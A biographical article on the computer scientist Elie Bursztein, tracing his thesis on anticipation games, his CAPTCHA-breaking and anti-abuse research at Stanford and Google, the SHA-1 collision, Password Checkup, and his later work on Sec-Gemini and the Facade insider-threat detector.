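# Elie Bursztein: his career in computer security and AI

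## Doctoral work in France and research at Stanford, to 2011

Elie Bursztein is a French computer scientist who works on computer security and artificial intelligence. He received his doctorate in 2008 from the École normale supérieure de Cachan, near Paris, then did postdoctoral research at Stanford University until late 2011, when he moved to Google. There he led anti-abuse research, which studies how criminals and spammers misuse online services and their users' accounts, and how to stop them. According to his website, he has worked at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, since 2023 and is a Distinguished Research Scientist there. He leads the development of Sec-Gemini, an experimental AI system for security analysts.

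Much of his work at Stanford concerned CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, which websites use to keep bots out. His later work on machine learning also deals with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a system misclassify them.

Bursztein studied engineering at EPITA, a computing school in Paris, from 1998 to 2004. His master's degree in computer science from Paris Diderot University is dated 2003–2004 in his curriculum vitae and 2005 in other accounts. He began his doctorate at Cachan in 2005.

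### Anticipation games

In his doctoral thesis, *Anticipation games*, Bursztein (2008) proposed a way to predict how an attack on a computer network would spread and which defence would stop it at a tolerable cost. He wrote it under Jean Goubault-Larrecq and defended it on 26 November 2008. The DGA, the French defence procurement agency, funded the work. One of the two reviewers was Jeannette Wing, of Carnegie Mellon University and the US National Science Foundation. She and a co-author had made the only earlier attempt Bursztein could find to apply game theory to network risk.

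He opens with a 2004 breakdown at the French mobile operator Bouygues. Two authentication servers failed, the fault spread, and six million subscribers could neither make nor receive calls for several hours. Most of the damage came from everything that depended on those two servers, and existing network analysis tools ignored such dependencies. Some could handle tens of thousands of machines, but they relied on the assumption that an action available to an intruder stays available forever, so they could not account for an administrator making repairs in the meantime.

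An anticipation game models both people as players who act against each other over time on the same network. Its lower layer is a dependency graph. Each node is a file or a service, such as a web server, and an arrow runs from each node to those it depends on. Nodes that do the same job count as equivalent, so the loss of one need not bring down whatever relies on it. The graph stays fixed during play, but the players change a table of true-or-false entries that records whether each node is available, vulnerable, open to the outside, compromised and so on.

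They change it by applying rules. Each rule specifies a condition, which player may use it, the minimum time the action takes, and its effect. Under one of the intruder's rules, roughly, a service that is available, vulnerable, reachable from outside and not yet compromised becomes compromised after five time units. The condition must hold throughout that time. Both players can act at once, so if the administrator finishes first and makes the intruder's condition false, the intruder's action fails. Bursztein calls this the element of surprise.

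The smallest example in the thesis has a single vulnerable service. The intruder needs 3 time units to compromise it. The administrator can patch it in two ways, a slow one that takes 6 units and a fast one that takes 1. Both players start at time 0. If the administrator picks the slow patch, the intruder finishes at time 3 and has the service. If the administrator picks the fast patch, the vulnerability disappears at time 1, and the attack fails at time 3 because there is no longer a vulnerable service to attack. (A typeset copy of the rules gives the fast patch 3 units, but the program's input file and its output both use 1.)

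With more nodes, the outcome is hard to work out by eye. A second example has six: a file-transfer server, a web page that it updates, a web server for that page, and a second web server with its own copy of the page, which a secure connection refreshes at intervals. In one run, the intruder takes over the file-transfer server at time 5, alters the page at time 10 and takes over the first web server at time 15, then has to wait 300 time units for the altered page to reach the second server. The administrator closes the file-transfer server to outsiders at time 20 and has cleaned all three compromised nodes by time 110. When the copy is due to be refreshed at time 315, the original page is clean again, so the attack fails. NetQi, the program Bursztein wrote to explore such games, went through all 327,834 distinct runs of this example in about five minutes on a laptop.

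Bursztein added costs and rewards to the game because a run in which the defence happens to hold is of limited use to someone choosing a defence. Every action has a cost, and some actions earn the player the value of the node they affect. In his example, an attack through a flaw that nobody else knows about (a "zero-day") takes 2 time units and costs 20,000, while an attack with a publicly available exploit takes 7 units and costs 5,000. A patch takes 3 units and costs 500. Blocking outside access to a service takes 1 unit, but it costs 10,000 because it also shuts out legitimate users, and it earns nothing because the flaw is still there.

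The values of the nodes can come from the administrator or from a formula that Bursztein modelled on the methods search engines use to rank web pages:

value of a node = 1 + the sum, over every node that depends on it, of (value of that node × its share of all observed requests, in per cent)

Two client computers are worth 1 each, and each sends 10% of the network's requests to a web server, so that server's value is 1 + 10 + 10 = 21. A mail server with two clients at 15% each has a value of 1 + 15 + 15 = 31. The database behind both servers receives 20% of requests from the web server and 30% from the mail server, so its value is 1 + 21 × 20 + 31 × 30 = 1,351. Bursztein concedes that the choice of formula is debatable.

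NetQi then looks for what he calls a strategy, the run that meets a player's conditions and does best on that player's numerical goals. Searching only for the cheapest successful defence turns up runs in which the intruder blunders, so he had NetQi look for runs in which the intruder spends as much as possible and, among those, for the one that costs the administrator least. In the example, the administrator blocks both exposed services, patches them one after the other and reopens each. This takes 10 time units and costs 21,000, and two zero-day attacks worth 40,000 fail. If the administrator cannot block services, an intruder with zero-days always wins. Bursztein calls such solutions dominant strategies, but he uses the term more loosely than is usual in game theory, where a dominant strategy must do at least as well as every alternative against anything the opponent might try, which a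 single run cannot establish.

The model's expressiveness increases the computing time it needs. Bursztein proved that checking a property of an anticipation game is EXPTIME-complete, which means that in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the game. NetQi still found an exact defence for a network of 5,200 nodes and 27,000 dependencies in 2.4 seconds. Searching for the best attack on the same network took 55 seconds and required a shortcut that does not guarantee the best answer. In a harder test, with several cooperating sites and a set of decoy servers, the exact search took 0.1 seconds for 40 services and 1,020 seconds for 50, and beyond that he had to use the shortcut again. A script generated the large networks, so these results show how fast NetQi runs but not how well the model would predict a real intrusion.

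The game requires a description of the network: which services run on it, which of them outsiders can reach, which have known flaws, and what depends on what. The description goes out of date whenever a flaw comes to light or a machine changes, and on a large network nobody can maintain it by hand. Bursztein combined two existing scanners, Nmap for the services and Nessus for the flaws, with his own tool, NetAnalyzer, which infers dependencies from recorded traffic. He described the result as only a prototype. The rules also need a time and a cost for every action, and he warned that his own figures were only of the right order of magnitude, since the true ones vary with the network and the kind of attacker. The game includes only attacks for which someone has written a rule.

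### Stanford

Bursztein's curriculum vitae gives no date for his arrival at Stanford, but he was publishing with people there by 2009. That year he spoke at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas with Hristo Bojinov, and they wrote a paper on attacks against web applications with Dan Boneh, a Stanford cryptographer. Bursztein's work in these years has little of the formalism of his thesis. He and his colleagues mostly tried to defeat protections that millions of people already relied on.

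One such protection was private browsing, a browser mode that should leave no record of a session on the computer. In 2010 Gaurav Aggarwal, Bursztein, Collin Jackson and Boneh defined what the mode should protect against and compared the major browsers with that standard. They found that private sessions could still leave traces, including through browser extensions and plug-ins.

Bursztein also worked on cheating in online games. In many strategy games, a player's computer stores the state of the whole map, including the opponent's units, but the game doesn't display what the player should not see. In 2010, Bursztein, Jocelyn Lagarenne and Boneh presented Kartograph, a tool that reads this hidden information from the computer's memory. A year later, with Mike Hamburg, they published OpenConflict, a system that sends each computer only the information its player is allowed to see, so a cheat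 finds nothing extra in memory.

### CAPTCHAs

Bursztein's longest line of work at Stanford, with the computer science professor John Mitchell, began with a study of how well people solve CAPTCHAs. For *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?*, Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues (2010) collected puzzles from the 21 most widely used schemes, 13 with images and 8 with sound. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to solve them, and sent some of the image puzzles to an underground service that charged half a cent per puzzle. Three people attempted each puzzle, which gave more than 318,000 answers.

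The researchers had copied the puzzles from live websites and did not have the correct answers, so they mainly measured how often all three people typed the same thing. On average, all three agreed on 71% of image puzzles but only 31% of audio puzzles. Agreement on image puzzles was 93% for Authorize.net, a payment company, and 35% for the Russian webmail provider Mail.ru. About half of the workers who started on audio puzzles gave up. People whose first language was not English were slower, and they were less accurate on puzzles that used English words.

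Paid Mechanical Turk workers may try less hard than customers who want to get into their accounts, and data from eBay suggest that they did. Over a week in November 2009, eBay served nearly 14 million CAPTCHAs and its users solved 98.5% of them correctly, compared with an estimated 93% for eBay's image CAPTCHAs in the study. (The figures for two consecutive days are identical, presumably because of a copying error, but the failure rate hardly varies over the week.) The Mechanical Turk results therefore probably overstate the trouble ordinary users have, at least with an easy scheme like eBay's. Audio CAPTCHAs, which blind users depend on, made up 0.77% of those eBay served, more than the researchers had expected.

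Bursztein and colleagues also noticed that Mechanical Turk was cheaper and more accurate than the underground service, which is useful to an attacker. Anyone can pay people to solve a CAPTCHA, no matter how well it resists software.

*Stanford computer scientists find Internet security flaw* (Fellet, 2011) describes the group's 2011 software attack on the audio puzzles of Digg, eBay, Microsoft, Yahoo and reCAPTCHA, a company that supplied CAPTCHAs to other sites. Their program, Decaptcha, first learned the sound pattern of each letter and digit. It then removed the background noise from a new recording and matched each remaining burst of energy with a stored pattern. It solved about half of Microsoft's audio puzzles and about 1% of reCAPTCHA's. According to a later paper by the group, a purpose-built classifier could solve more than 75% of eBay's, while a state-of-the-art speech recogniser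 solved no more than 1%.

To find out which kinds of noise help, the researchers generated 4 million audio puzzles. Decaptcha still solved 60 to 80% of those with static or echoes, but only about 1% of those with garbled voices or music with lyrics, because such sounds produce bursts of energy that look like spoken digits. The researchers advised designers to use background sounds that carry meaning, or whole words instead of strings of letters. This advice is hard to reconcile with the 2010 results, because people already found audio puzzles hard, and Google's and reCAPTCHA's already had voices in the background. Fellet reports that the team warned against making the puzzles too hard for legitimate users, and Bursztein admitted that no good replacement existed yet.

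The attack on text puzzles covered more sites. In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) tested an image version of Decaptcha on 15 schemes and broke 13 of them. The program cleans up the image, for instance by removing a background pattern, and cuts it into single characters. It then resizes the pieces to a standard size, identifies each character with a classifier trained on labelled examples, and corrects the result, with a spelling check where the puzzle uses real words.

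| Share of puzzles solved | Sites |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Authorize.net, Blizzard, Captchas.net, Megaupload, NIH |
| 25–49% | eBay, Reddit, Slashdot, Wikipedia |
| 10–24% | CNN, Digg |
| 1–10% | Baidu, Skyrock |
| No successful attack | Google, reCAPTCHA |

Whether a scheme counts as broken when a program solves 5% of its puzzles depends on the threshold. Designers had aimed for programs to succeed no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Bursztein and colleagues thought this unrealistic and set the threshold at 1%, measured on at least 1,000 puzzles the program had never seen. That threshold is generous to the sites, since a spammer with many computers can keep trying. Bursztein and colleagues broke seven of the 13 schemes without any new algorithm.

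The schemes failed mostly at the second step, the cutting. Once a program has isolated the characters, recognising them is easy, and the choice of classifier made little difference. In a test on single defences, one standard classifier still succeeded 61% of the time against heavy distortion, and another 62% of the time against a mix of five elaborate fonts. Designers therefore tried to prevent the cutting by drawing lines through the text or pushing the letters together. But several used the same number of characters in every puzzle, or characters of equal size, which helps a program guess where to cut even when it cannot detect the gaps. eBay's and Baidu's puzzles were broken this way.

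The paper therefore recommends varying the number and size of characters, bending the text into a wave, and closing up the gaps or overlaying lines. Larger character sets confuse people and do little to stop programs. The paper also recommends that sites keep a second scheme ready for when someone breaks the first. In an interview for CRN's *CAPTCHA Security Weak On Popular Websites*, Bursztein blamed the high failure rate on sites that had designed their own puzzles and never tested them properly. He added that they could make the puzzles easier for people, without losing security, by using fewer characters on a plain background.

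Part of the evidence for this advice came from puzzles that the team generated to imitate real ones. On four of five schemes, people did about as well on the imitations as on the originals. On the fifth, reCAPTCHA, they solved 93% of the imitations but an estimated 72 to 75% of the real puzzles. So the generator had not reproduced whatever made reCAPTCHA hard for people, and reCAPTCHA was one of the two schemes that the program had failed to break.

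On his web page for the paper, Bursztein now warns that both the attacks and the design guidelines are obsolete, because generalised techniques for breaking text CAPTCHAs have since appeared. He remained interested in usability, and at Google he designed new CAPTCHAs with several of his 2010 co-authors, as Bursztein, Moscicki and colleagues describe in *Easy Does It*.

Bursztein seems to have moved to Google in the last months of 2011. He was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford in May 2011, when Fellet wrote about the audio attack, and he still listed a Stanford address on the text-CAPTCHA paper that October. His website gives 2011 as the year he joined Google, but no month.

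## Anti-abuse research at Google, 2011 to 2023

Google hired Bursztein as a research scientist to work on web security. In an interview for Infosec's *Working at Google*, he said he chose the company over Twitter because it had a wider range of products to work on. In one early project, he wrote a demonstration that exploited unencrypted traffic from Apple's App Store to hijack the connection and install an app of his choice on an iPhone. By his account, getting Apple to encrypt those connections took about a year.

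As Google added more products, fake accounts, fake downloads and fake views also increased. Bursztein was working on Gmail, user accounts and black markets when his director asked him to build a research team for such problems. She thought the research would be better if it started from what the product engineers were struggling with. He had never managed anyone and says he was a horrible manager at first. The first person he managed was Kurt Thomas, who became a co-author of many of his later papers. The team's first task was to improve Gmail's filters against spam and phishing (messages and web pages that trick people into handing over their passwords).

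Bursztein does not say when he began leading Google's anti-abuse research team, but accounts of his career usually put it in 2014. That November, USA Today's *Hijackers get up close and personal with hacked accounts* (2014) described him as the leader of the anti-abuse team at Google's headquarters, and SecurityWeek quoted him as Anti-Abuse Research Lead. The same accounts say he led both security and anti-abuse research from 2017. Infosec also describes him in that wider role, but Google still called him the leader of its anti-abuse research team in February 2017, so the change probably came later that year, if the date is right.

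In most of its studies, the team first measured attacks on real users, often with data that only Google had, and then used the results to change a product. But in at least two cases, Google had made some of the changes before the paper appeared.

### Redesigning the CAPTCHA

The first of these studies continued work he had begun at Stanford. To make Google's CAPTCHA easier for people, Bursztein and colleagues tested combinations of visual features on more than 27,000 Mechanical Turk workers and surveyed users about which puzzles they preferred. They used the results to design two new schemes, which they tried on part of Google's live traffic. People solved 95.3% of the new puzzles. The researchers describe this as a 6.7% improvement, which implies an old rate of about 89%. Google then put the new design into general use.

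The live test avoids the main weakness of the 2010 study, its reliance on paid workers. But the traffic data are private, and a higher pass rate for people is useful only if the pass rate for programs doesn't rise as much. In the same year, Bursztein, Aigrain, Moscicki and Mitchell published *The End Is Nigh*, which describes a program that finds and recognises characters in a single step. This bypasses the defences against cutting that Bursztein had recommended in 2011. The program solved a third of the puzzles from reCAPTCHA, which Google had owned since 2009. In December 2014, Google introduced a version of reCAPTCHA that asks many users only to tick a box.

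### Account hijacking

In *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (2014), Bursztein, Benko and colleagues studied criminals who take over email accounts by hand. These hijackers read a victim's mail to look for ways to make money from it, whereas automated hijackers seize accounts in bulk, usually to send spam. Google saw about nine manual hijackings a day per million active users in 2012 and 2013. The researchers used 14 datasets from 2011 to 2014. Many were small because Google soon deletes or strips its login records, and because someone had to check phishing reports by hand, as users often report ordinary spam as phishing.

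To see how fast hijackers work, the researchers entered a different fake Google login on each of 200 phishing pages. Hijackers tried 20% of the accounts within 30 minutes and half within seven hours. In real cases, they spent about three minutes deciding whether an account was worth exploiting, mostly by searching the mail for terms such as "wire transfer" and "bank". They abandoned unpromising accounts and spent another 15 to 20 minutes working out how to profit from each of the others. In the usual scam, they posed as the victim and wrote to the victim's contacts, claiming to have been mugged abroad and to need a loan urgently. The five hijackers Google briefly watched kept office hours, took lunch together and were mostly idle at weekends.

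The hijackers also took care not to stand out, trying fewer than ten accounts on average from each internet address. The researchers thought the hijackers chose their next victims from the address books of earlier ones. Over 60 days, manual hijackings were 36 times as common among 3,000 contacts of victims as among 3,000 random active users. Some of that gap may exist because friends at the same university receive the same phishing emails. In a separate sample of 100 phishing forms, more than 99% of the addresses people entered ended in .edu, the domain of American universities. The comparison doesn't separate this shared exposure from deliberate targeting.

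The paper gives some evidence that hijackers respond to changes in the product. In October 2011, hijackers who changed a victim's password also deleted the victim's mail in bulk 46% of the time, apparently so that the victim could not warn anyone. Google then let owners restore deleted mail and contacts, and by November 2012 the figure was 1.6%. Over the same period, the share of cases in which hijackers changed the recovery settings fell from 60% to 21%. These figures come from about 600 cases in each year, and other causes can't be ruled out, but the fall in deletions is very large. Google had already improved account recovery before the paper, which explains the improvements to other companies.

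Owners' chances of recovering a hijacked account depended heavily on the method they used. In February 2013, 81% of attempts by text message succeeded and 75% of those by a second email address, but only 14% of those by other methods, which included security questions and manual review. The researchers thought Google's best defence was to assess each login before granting access and to ask for further proof, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, if it looked suspicious. They would not disclose which signals Google uses for this, and they acknowledged that most of their results depend on proprietary data. When Google announced the study, it said hijackings had fallen by more than 99% over a few years. Much of the announcement appears in Manhattan College's *Phishing attacks on rise* (2014). Outsiders cannot check the figure, which covers every kind of hijacking and so does not show how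 much manual hijacking fell.

### Security questions

Security questions, such as the name of a first pet, were among the recovery methods that did badly. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015), which Bursztein co-wrote, measured how easily an attacker could guess the answers and how often users forgot their own. It used hundreds of millions of answers from Google users and about 11 million account recovery claims from 2013.

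For the guessing, they assumed an attacker who knows how common each answer is and tries the most popular ones first:

| Question | Users | Guesses | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite food | English-speaking | 1 | 19.7% |
| Frequent-flyer number | English-speaking | 1 | 4.2% |
| Favourite food | Korean-speaking | 10 | 43% |
| City of birth | Korean-speaking | 10 | 39% |
| First teacher's name | Arabic-speaking | 10 | 24% |
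| Father's middle name | Spanish-speaking | 10 | 21% |

A real attacker doesn't have Google's list of answers but can get a good approximation. The researchers put two of the questions to 1,000 people through a crowdsourcing service. According to a 2016 blog summary of *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, this took less than a day and cost $100, and the replies worked very well as a list of guesses. (The favourite food was pizza.)

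The figure for frequent-flyer numbers is odd because no two people should have the same number. The duplicates arose because many users had made up their answers. In a survey, 37% of those who admitted to this said they wanted to make the answer harder to guess, but people invent the same false answers, which makes them easier to guess. They also forget invented answers more often than true ones.

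People often forgot even true answers. *New Research* (Bursztein and Caron, 2015), a post on Google's security blog, reports that 40% of English-speaking users in the United States could not recall their answer when they needed it. People remembered a frequent-flyer number only 9% of the time and a library card number 22% of the time. Asking two questions doesn't help much. With city of birth and father's middle name together, an attacker with ten guesses would succeed only 1% of the time, but owners would remember both answers only 59% of the time. These figures were calculated, since Google never asked for two answers. Both match the product of the single-question rates, as if remembering one answer had no bearing on remembering the other.

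On his website, Bursztein lists the project as deprecating security questions at Google after completing the study, but the order of events is less clear. The hijacking paper, published six months earlier, reported that Google had already stopped letting new users set security questions, and Bursztein and Caron wrote that Google had for years used them only as a last resort. The study's recovery data date from 2013, so it may have influenced these decisions before it came out, but its publication did not start the change. Publication gave other websites a reason to follow. Outsiders later repeated part of the analysis on 3.9 million answers leaked in plain text from a dating site, and also found that some users don't answer truthfully and that this can make answers easier to guess.

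### Password Checkup

The team next studied how hijackers get passwords. From March 2016 to March 2017, Thomas, Bursztein and colleagues searched black markets and collected criminals' tools for phishing and recording keystrokes. Google (2017) reported that the researchers found 788,000 logins stolen with keystroke recorders, 12 million stolen by phishing and 3.3 billion exposed in breaches of other companies. When they compared the stolen passwords with those of Google accounts, between 7% and 25% matched, depending on the source. Google used the results to secure 67 million accounts before anyone abused them.

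Google could do this only for its own accounts. Most people use the same password on several sites, so an attacker can take a list of usernames and passwords stolen from one site and try them on many others, which is called credential stuffing. The victims usually don't know about the list. Publishing it would help attackers, and asking users to send their passwords to Google for checking would create a new risk.

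*Protecting Accounts from Credential Stuffing with Password Breach Alerting* (2019), by Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, describes a way round this problem. Bursztein and Dan Boneh, his former colleague at Stanford, were among the authors. The method, which Google released as Password Checkup, works as follows:

1. Google runs every stolen username and password pair through a deliberately slow hash function, which turns it into a number that nobody can easily turn back. It then encrypts this number, X, with a secret key b. The result is X^b (the "power" here is an operation on points of an elliptic curve). Google sorts the results into groups by the first few bits of a hash.
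2. When a user signs in to a website, the browser runs the username and password through the same slow hash function and gets H. It picks a random secret a and sends Google H^a, together with the few bits that identify the group.
3. Google can't recover H, because it doesn't know a. It applies its own key to what it received and sends back H^(ab), along with every X^b in the group.
4. The browser removes its own secret by raising H^(ab) to the power 1/a, which leaves H^b. If H^b is in the group, the password has leaked and the browser warns the user.

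The method works because the order of the two encryptions doesn't matter. The browser receives a group of other people's stolen logins but can't decrypt them without b. Google learns only which group the user's login falls in. A two-byte prefix gives 65,536 groups, so a database of 4 billion logins has about 61,000 in each.

Those few bits still leak a little information. Li, Pal and colleagues showed in *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials* (2019) that if the bits depend on the password, an attacker who sees them can in some settings guess it up to 12 times as effectively. The version built into Chrome takes the bits from the username alone, which removes this problem.

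Google released Password Checkup as a Chrome extension in February 2019. In the first month, nearly 670,000 people used it for 21 million logins, and 1.5% of those logins, about 316,000, involved a leaked username and password. The extension detected a password change in response to 26% of the warnings, and most of the new passwords were at least as strong as the old ones. People who install a security extension are presumably more careful than average, so the general public may well reuse leaked passwords more often and change them less often. The usage data belong to Google, but the protocol is public, so other cryptographers can examine it, as Li and colleagues did. Google added the check to its password manager and to Chrome later in 2019.

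### The SHA-1 collision

The team's best-known result, on the hash function SHA-1, did not use Google's private data. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which software uses to verify the file's identity. A collision is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint, which makes the fingerprint useless as proof of identity. SHA-1, a US standard from 1995, produces 160-bit fingerprints. Collisions must exist because there are more possible files than fingerprints, but finding one by trying files at random would take about 2^80 attempts.

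Cryptographers had known since 2005 that there should be a faster way to find SHA-1 collisions, but nobody had produced a collision for the full function. Marc Stevens, of the Dutch research institute CWI, had developed the best theoretical attack. In 2015 he and Bursztein began working to carry it out on Google's computers, and in February 2017 they and three colleagues published *The First Collision for Full SHA-1*.

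SHA-1 reads a file in blocks of 64 bytes and updates an internal state after each one. The attack starts with two files that begin identically, so their states match. It then looks for a pair of slightly different blocks, one for each file, that make the states differ only in a small, planned way. A second pair of blocks cancels that difference. The states are then identical again, so the two files will have the same fingerprint as long as any data added to one is also added to the other.

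The search took the equivalent of 2^63.1 SHA-1 computations, more than 100,000 times fewer than a brute-force search would need. It still required computation equivalent to about 6,500 years on a single processor core plus 100 years on a single graphics processor.

The cryptanalysis came mainly from CWI. Stevens designed the attack, and Pierre Karpman worked on the cryptanalysis with him and wrote the first version of the program for graphics processors. Google supplied the computers. Yarik Markov, a Google engineer, made the program run across many machines, and his colleague Ange Albertini worked out how to turn the colliding blocks into two PDF documents that look different. He placed the differing bytes so that they determine which of two images is displayed. Bursztein led Google's side. Infosec introduces him as the man who "broke SHA-1", which leaves out Stevens's role in designing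 the attack.

Anyone can download the two PDFs and verify that their fingerprints match without having to trust Google. They can also reuse the colliding blocks to make other pairs of PDFs with very little computation. Google added a check for such files to Gmail. Chrome had stopped accepting website certificates signed with SHA-1 a month earlier, so the collision mattered mostly for software that still used the function, such as the version-control system Git. Git soon adopted a collision detector that Stevens had written.

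### Child safety, Gmail and security keys

In 2019 Bursztein, Thomas and colleagues published *Rethinking the Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Imagery on the Internet* with staff of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse to which online companies report such material. They analysed 23.4 million reports from 1998 to 2017, of which 9.6 million, about 40%, came in 2017. The rise partly reflects better detection, since companies were scanning more of what their users uploaded, so it doesn't directly measure how much of this material was circulating. NCMEC and the police could no longer keep up with the reports, and the researchers proposed using machine learning to sort them and to find images that nobody had reported before. Google had started offering other organisations a classifier for that purpose in 2018. For legal and ethical reasons, outsiders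 can't check the underlying reports.

Bursztein's team also used machine learning to scan Gmail attachments. Malicious documents were hard for existing scanners to detect because attackers kept changing them. Of those that Gmail blocked, 63% differed from one day to the next. The new scanner, which Google introduced at the end of 2019, opens each Office document, extracts any macros (small programs), undoes attempts to disguise them, and passes the resulting features to a neural network. In February 2020, Bursztein and two colleagues reported on Google's security blog that it had raised the daily detection of Office documents with malicious scripts by 10%. This gain is for the whole system, since the new scanner ran alongside the older ones. Google gave no error rates that would allow a comparison with other products.

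RETVec (2023), by Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, deals with spammers who misspell words or swap letters for similar-looking symbols to get past a filter. A neural network needs text as numbers, and the usual method looks up words or parts of words in a fixed vocabulary, which fails when a word is misspelled. RETVec instead encodes each character of a word and runs the result through a small network trained to give a word and its misspellings nearly the same numbers. According to Google, Gmail detected 38% more spam and wrongly flagged 19.4% fewer messages after replacing its previous method with RETVec. The code is public and can be tested, but outsiders can't check the Gmail figures.

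Another project concerned security keys, small devices that prove who someone is by signing a message from a website. A large quantum computer could forge their current signatures, but the newer schemes designed to resist such an attack have had less scrutiny and may have undiscovered flaws. Bursztein's Google Research profile, *Elie Bursztein*, lists a 2023 paper, with Diana Ghinea as first author, that combines a current scheme, ECDSA, with a newer one, Dilithium, so that a forger would have to break both. The newer signatures need much more memory and computing time, but the researchers got the combination to run on a security key's modest hardware. They published the code so that others could repeat the test on a standard development kit.

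## AI and security at Google DeepMind since 2023

After more than a decade in Google's security and anti-abuse research, Bursztein moved to Google DeepMind in 2023. Since then he has worked on using AI to defend computer systems and on protecting AI systems from attack. He described himself in an older biography as technical and research lead for AI cybersecurity at Google and DeepMind. His current title, Distinguished Research Scientist, indicates his seniority but not his team. His old and new jobs are not clearly separated, since he still introduces himself on his Google Research profile as the leader of the anti-abuse team. His recent papers also list his affiliation as Google, not Google DeepMind.

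### Who gains from AI

In a 2024 interview in Seoul for Asia Economy's *AI Lowering Attack and Defense Hurdles... Trust Boundaries Are Breaking Down*, Bursztein argued that AI favours defenders. Much of security is finding a few traces of an attacker in a huge amount of ordinary data. More data makes this harder for people but makes AI detection more accurate, so defenders can leave most of the analysis to AI and spend their own time on difficult cases. Attackers gain less because they still have to understand the whole system and find a weak point in it. The argument is strongest where defenders have data that attackers can't get, such as a company's internal logs.

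Bursztein's interest in AI and security predates his present job. In 2018 he gave a talk at the RSA security conference called *How to successfully harness AI to combat fraud and abuse*, and Gmail's neural-network scanner for attachments followed at the end of 2019.

He conceded in the interview that generative AI also helps attackers. Making a deepfake used to take some programming knowledge, but now anyone can make one, or get help with malware, by talking to a chatbot. He was thinking of criminals who imitate a relative's voice to demand money or pose as company executives on video. AI developers try to block such uses, but he thought it hard to say where the limits should be. For example, a model that can paint like an artist should not produce realistic nude photographs. People also keep finding prompts that get around models' restrictions.

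A year later he made the case for defenders more cautiously. In *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model*, Bursztein and Tishchenko (2025) started from the attackers' advantage, which is that defenders have to guard against every threat while an attacker needs only one flaw. They wrote that AI had the potential to shift the balance back to defenders. Whether it does depends largely on whether finding and exploiting a flaw remains hard work, as the 2024 argument assumed. A model that reads code quickly can do some of that work for attackers as well as defenders.

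### Sec-Gemini

Google announced Sec-Gemini v1 in April 2025. It combines a Gemini model with security data that Google updates almost continuously, including Google's threat intelligence, reports by its security firm Mandiant on groups of attackers, and OSV, its database of flaws in open-source software. In one example, an analyst asks about Salt Typhoon, and Sec-Gemini identifies it as a group of attackers and describes it. Some other models did not identify the group. When the analyst asks about the software flaws in that description, Sec-Gemini explains them and connects them with the attackers who use them.

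Bursztein and Tishchenko reported that Sec-Gemini beat the other models on two tests. The margin was at least 11% on CTI-MCQ, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about security threats, and at least 10.5% on CTI-RCM, in which a model reads the description of a flaw and assigns its cause to a category in a standard list. They attributed the lead to Sec-Gemini's data sources. They did not say whether the other models could look anything up, so the results may reflect the value of Google's data more than the system's skill at analysis.

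Both tests also consist of clear questions, each with one right answer. In a real incident, analysts have to work out what to ask, search incomplete logs for evidence, and decide when they know enough to act. Neither test measures whether Sec-Gemini makes analysts faster or more accurate.

*LLMs in the SOC*, an outside study by Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in security operations centres made to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly turned to the models for help making sense of something or gathering context. This is close to the job Google designed Sec-Gemini for, and to Bursztein's remark to Asia Economy that the key is to make AI an assistant to people. The study shows that analysts find such help useful enough to ask for, but it doesn't show that they catch more intruders. Bursztein also worked on this question at Google. In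 *Publications*, he lists a 2025 paper, *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, which he wrote with Diana Kramer and five other colleagues for SOUPS, a conference on usable privacy and security.

Google first offered Sec-Gemini free to selected organisations and professionals for research, and there is no sign of a general release since. The project was still active in January 2026, when Bursztein discussed it on Google's Cloud Security Podcast, in the episode *Why DeepMind Built a Security LLM Sec-Gemini* (2026). The topics included why DeepMind had built a dedicated system instead of adding to the regular Gemini, and whether Google uses it internally. His website still names him as the project's leader.

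Google introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in July 2026 to find, verify and help fix software flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, an AI Model for Cybersecurity* (2026). Sec-Gemini, by contrast, helps analysts understand threats and incidents. At first only government agencies and trusted partners could use the new model, through CodeMender, Google's system for repairing code. Google Cloud also offers AI Threat Defense, another newer platform, which brings together Gemini, CodeMender and the cloud security company Wiz. It is unclear whether either product draws on Sec-Gemini.

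### Facade

Facade is a more direct test of Bursztein's argument about data. It looks for Google employees who misuse their access to company files, or whose accounts someone else has taken over, and relies on records that only Google has. Google has used it since 2018, well before he moved to DeepMind. He and 12 co-authors wrote the paper on it, Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), *Facade*, which is in the proceedings of the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

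Whenever an employee opens a document, a database table or an internal web page, Facade runs two neural networks. One turns facts about the employee, such as whom they meet, whose code they review and who shares their manager, into a list of numbers. The other does the same for the document, using the people who have opened it recently. The suspicion score is the distance between the two lists:

score = cosine distance (employee's numbers, document's numbers)

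A score near 0 means the employee would be expected to open the document, and a score near 1 means it is far from their usual work. Too few attacks have been recorded to train such a system on, so the researchers trained it on a year of ordinary activity and made artificial suspicious cases by randomly pairing employees with things other people had opened.

The main difficulty is false alarms. At a company that logs 10 million events a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 10,000 alerts a day, and analysts would soon ignore them. To measure how well Facade avoids this problem, Kantchelian and colleagues had 15 Google employees play rogue insiders for two weeks. The volunteers chose their own methods and looked for confidential information outside their normal work, such as material on unreleased hardware or AI research. Their activity produced 980 recorded events among the company's normal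 traffic.

Analysts would have found the most suspicious of these events by checking 3 events in every million. But they would have had to check 1 in 10,000 to find events from most of the simulated attacks, which at Google means thousands a day. Facade therefore also ranks people by combining each person's unusual activity over a week. If analysts checked the ten highest-ranked people each day, they would catch three or four of the 15 attackers.

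Ten people a day is less than 0.01% of Google's workforce, which is why the researchers report a very low false-alarm rate. At that limit, though, Facade misses 11 or 12 of the 15. Kantchelian and colleagues accept these misses to keep the system usable for analysts. They also assume that an analyst who checks an attacker will recognise them as one.

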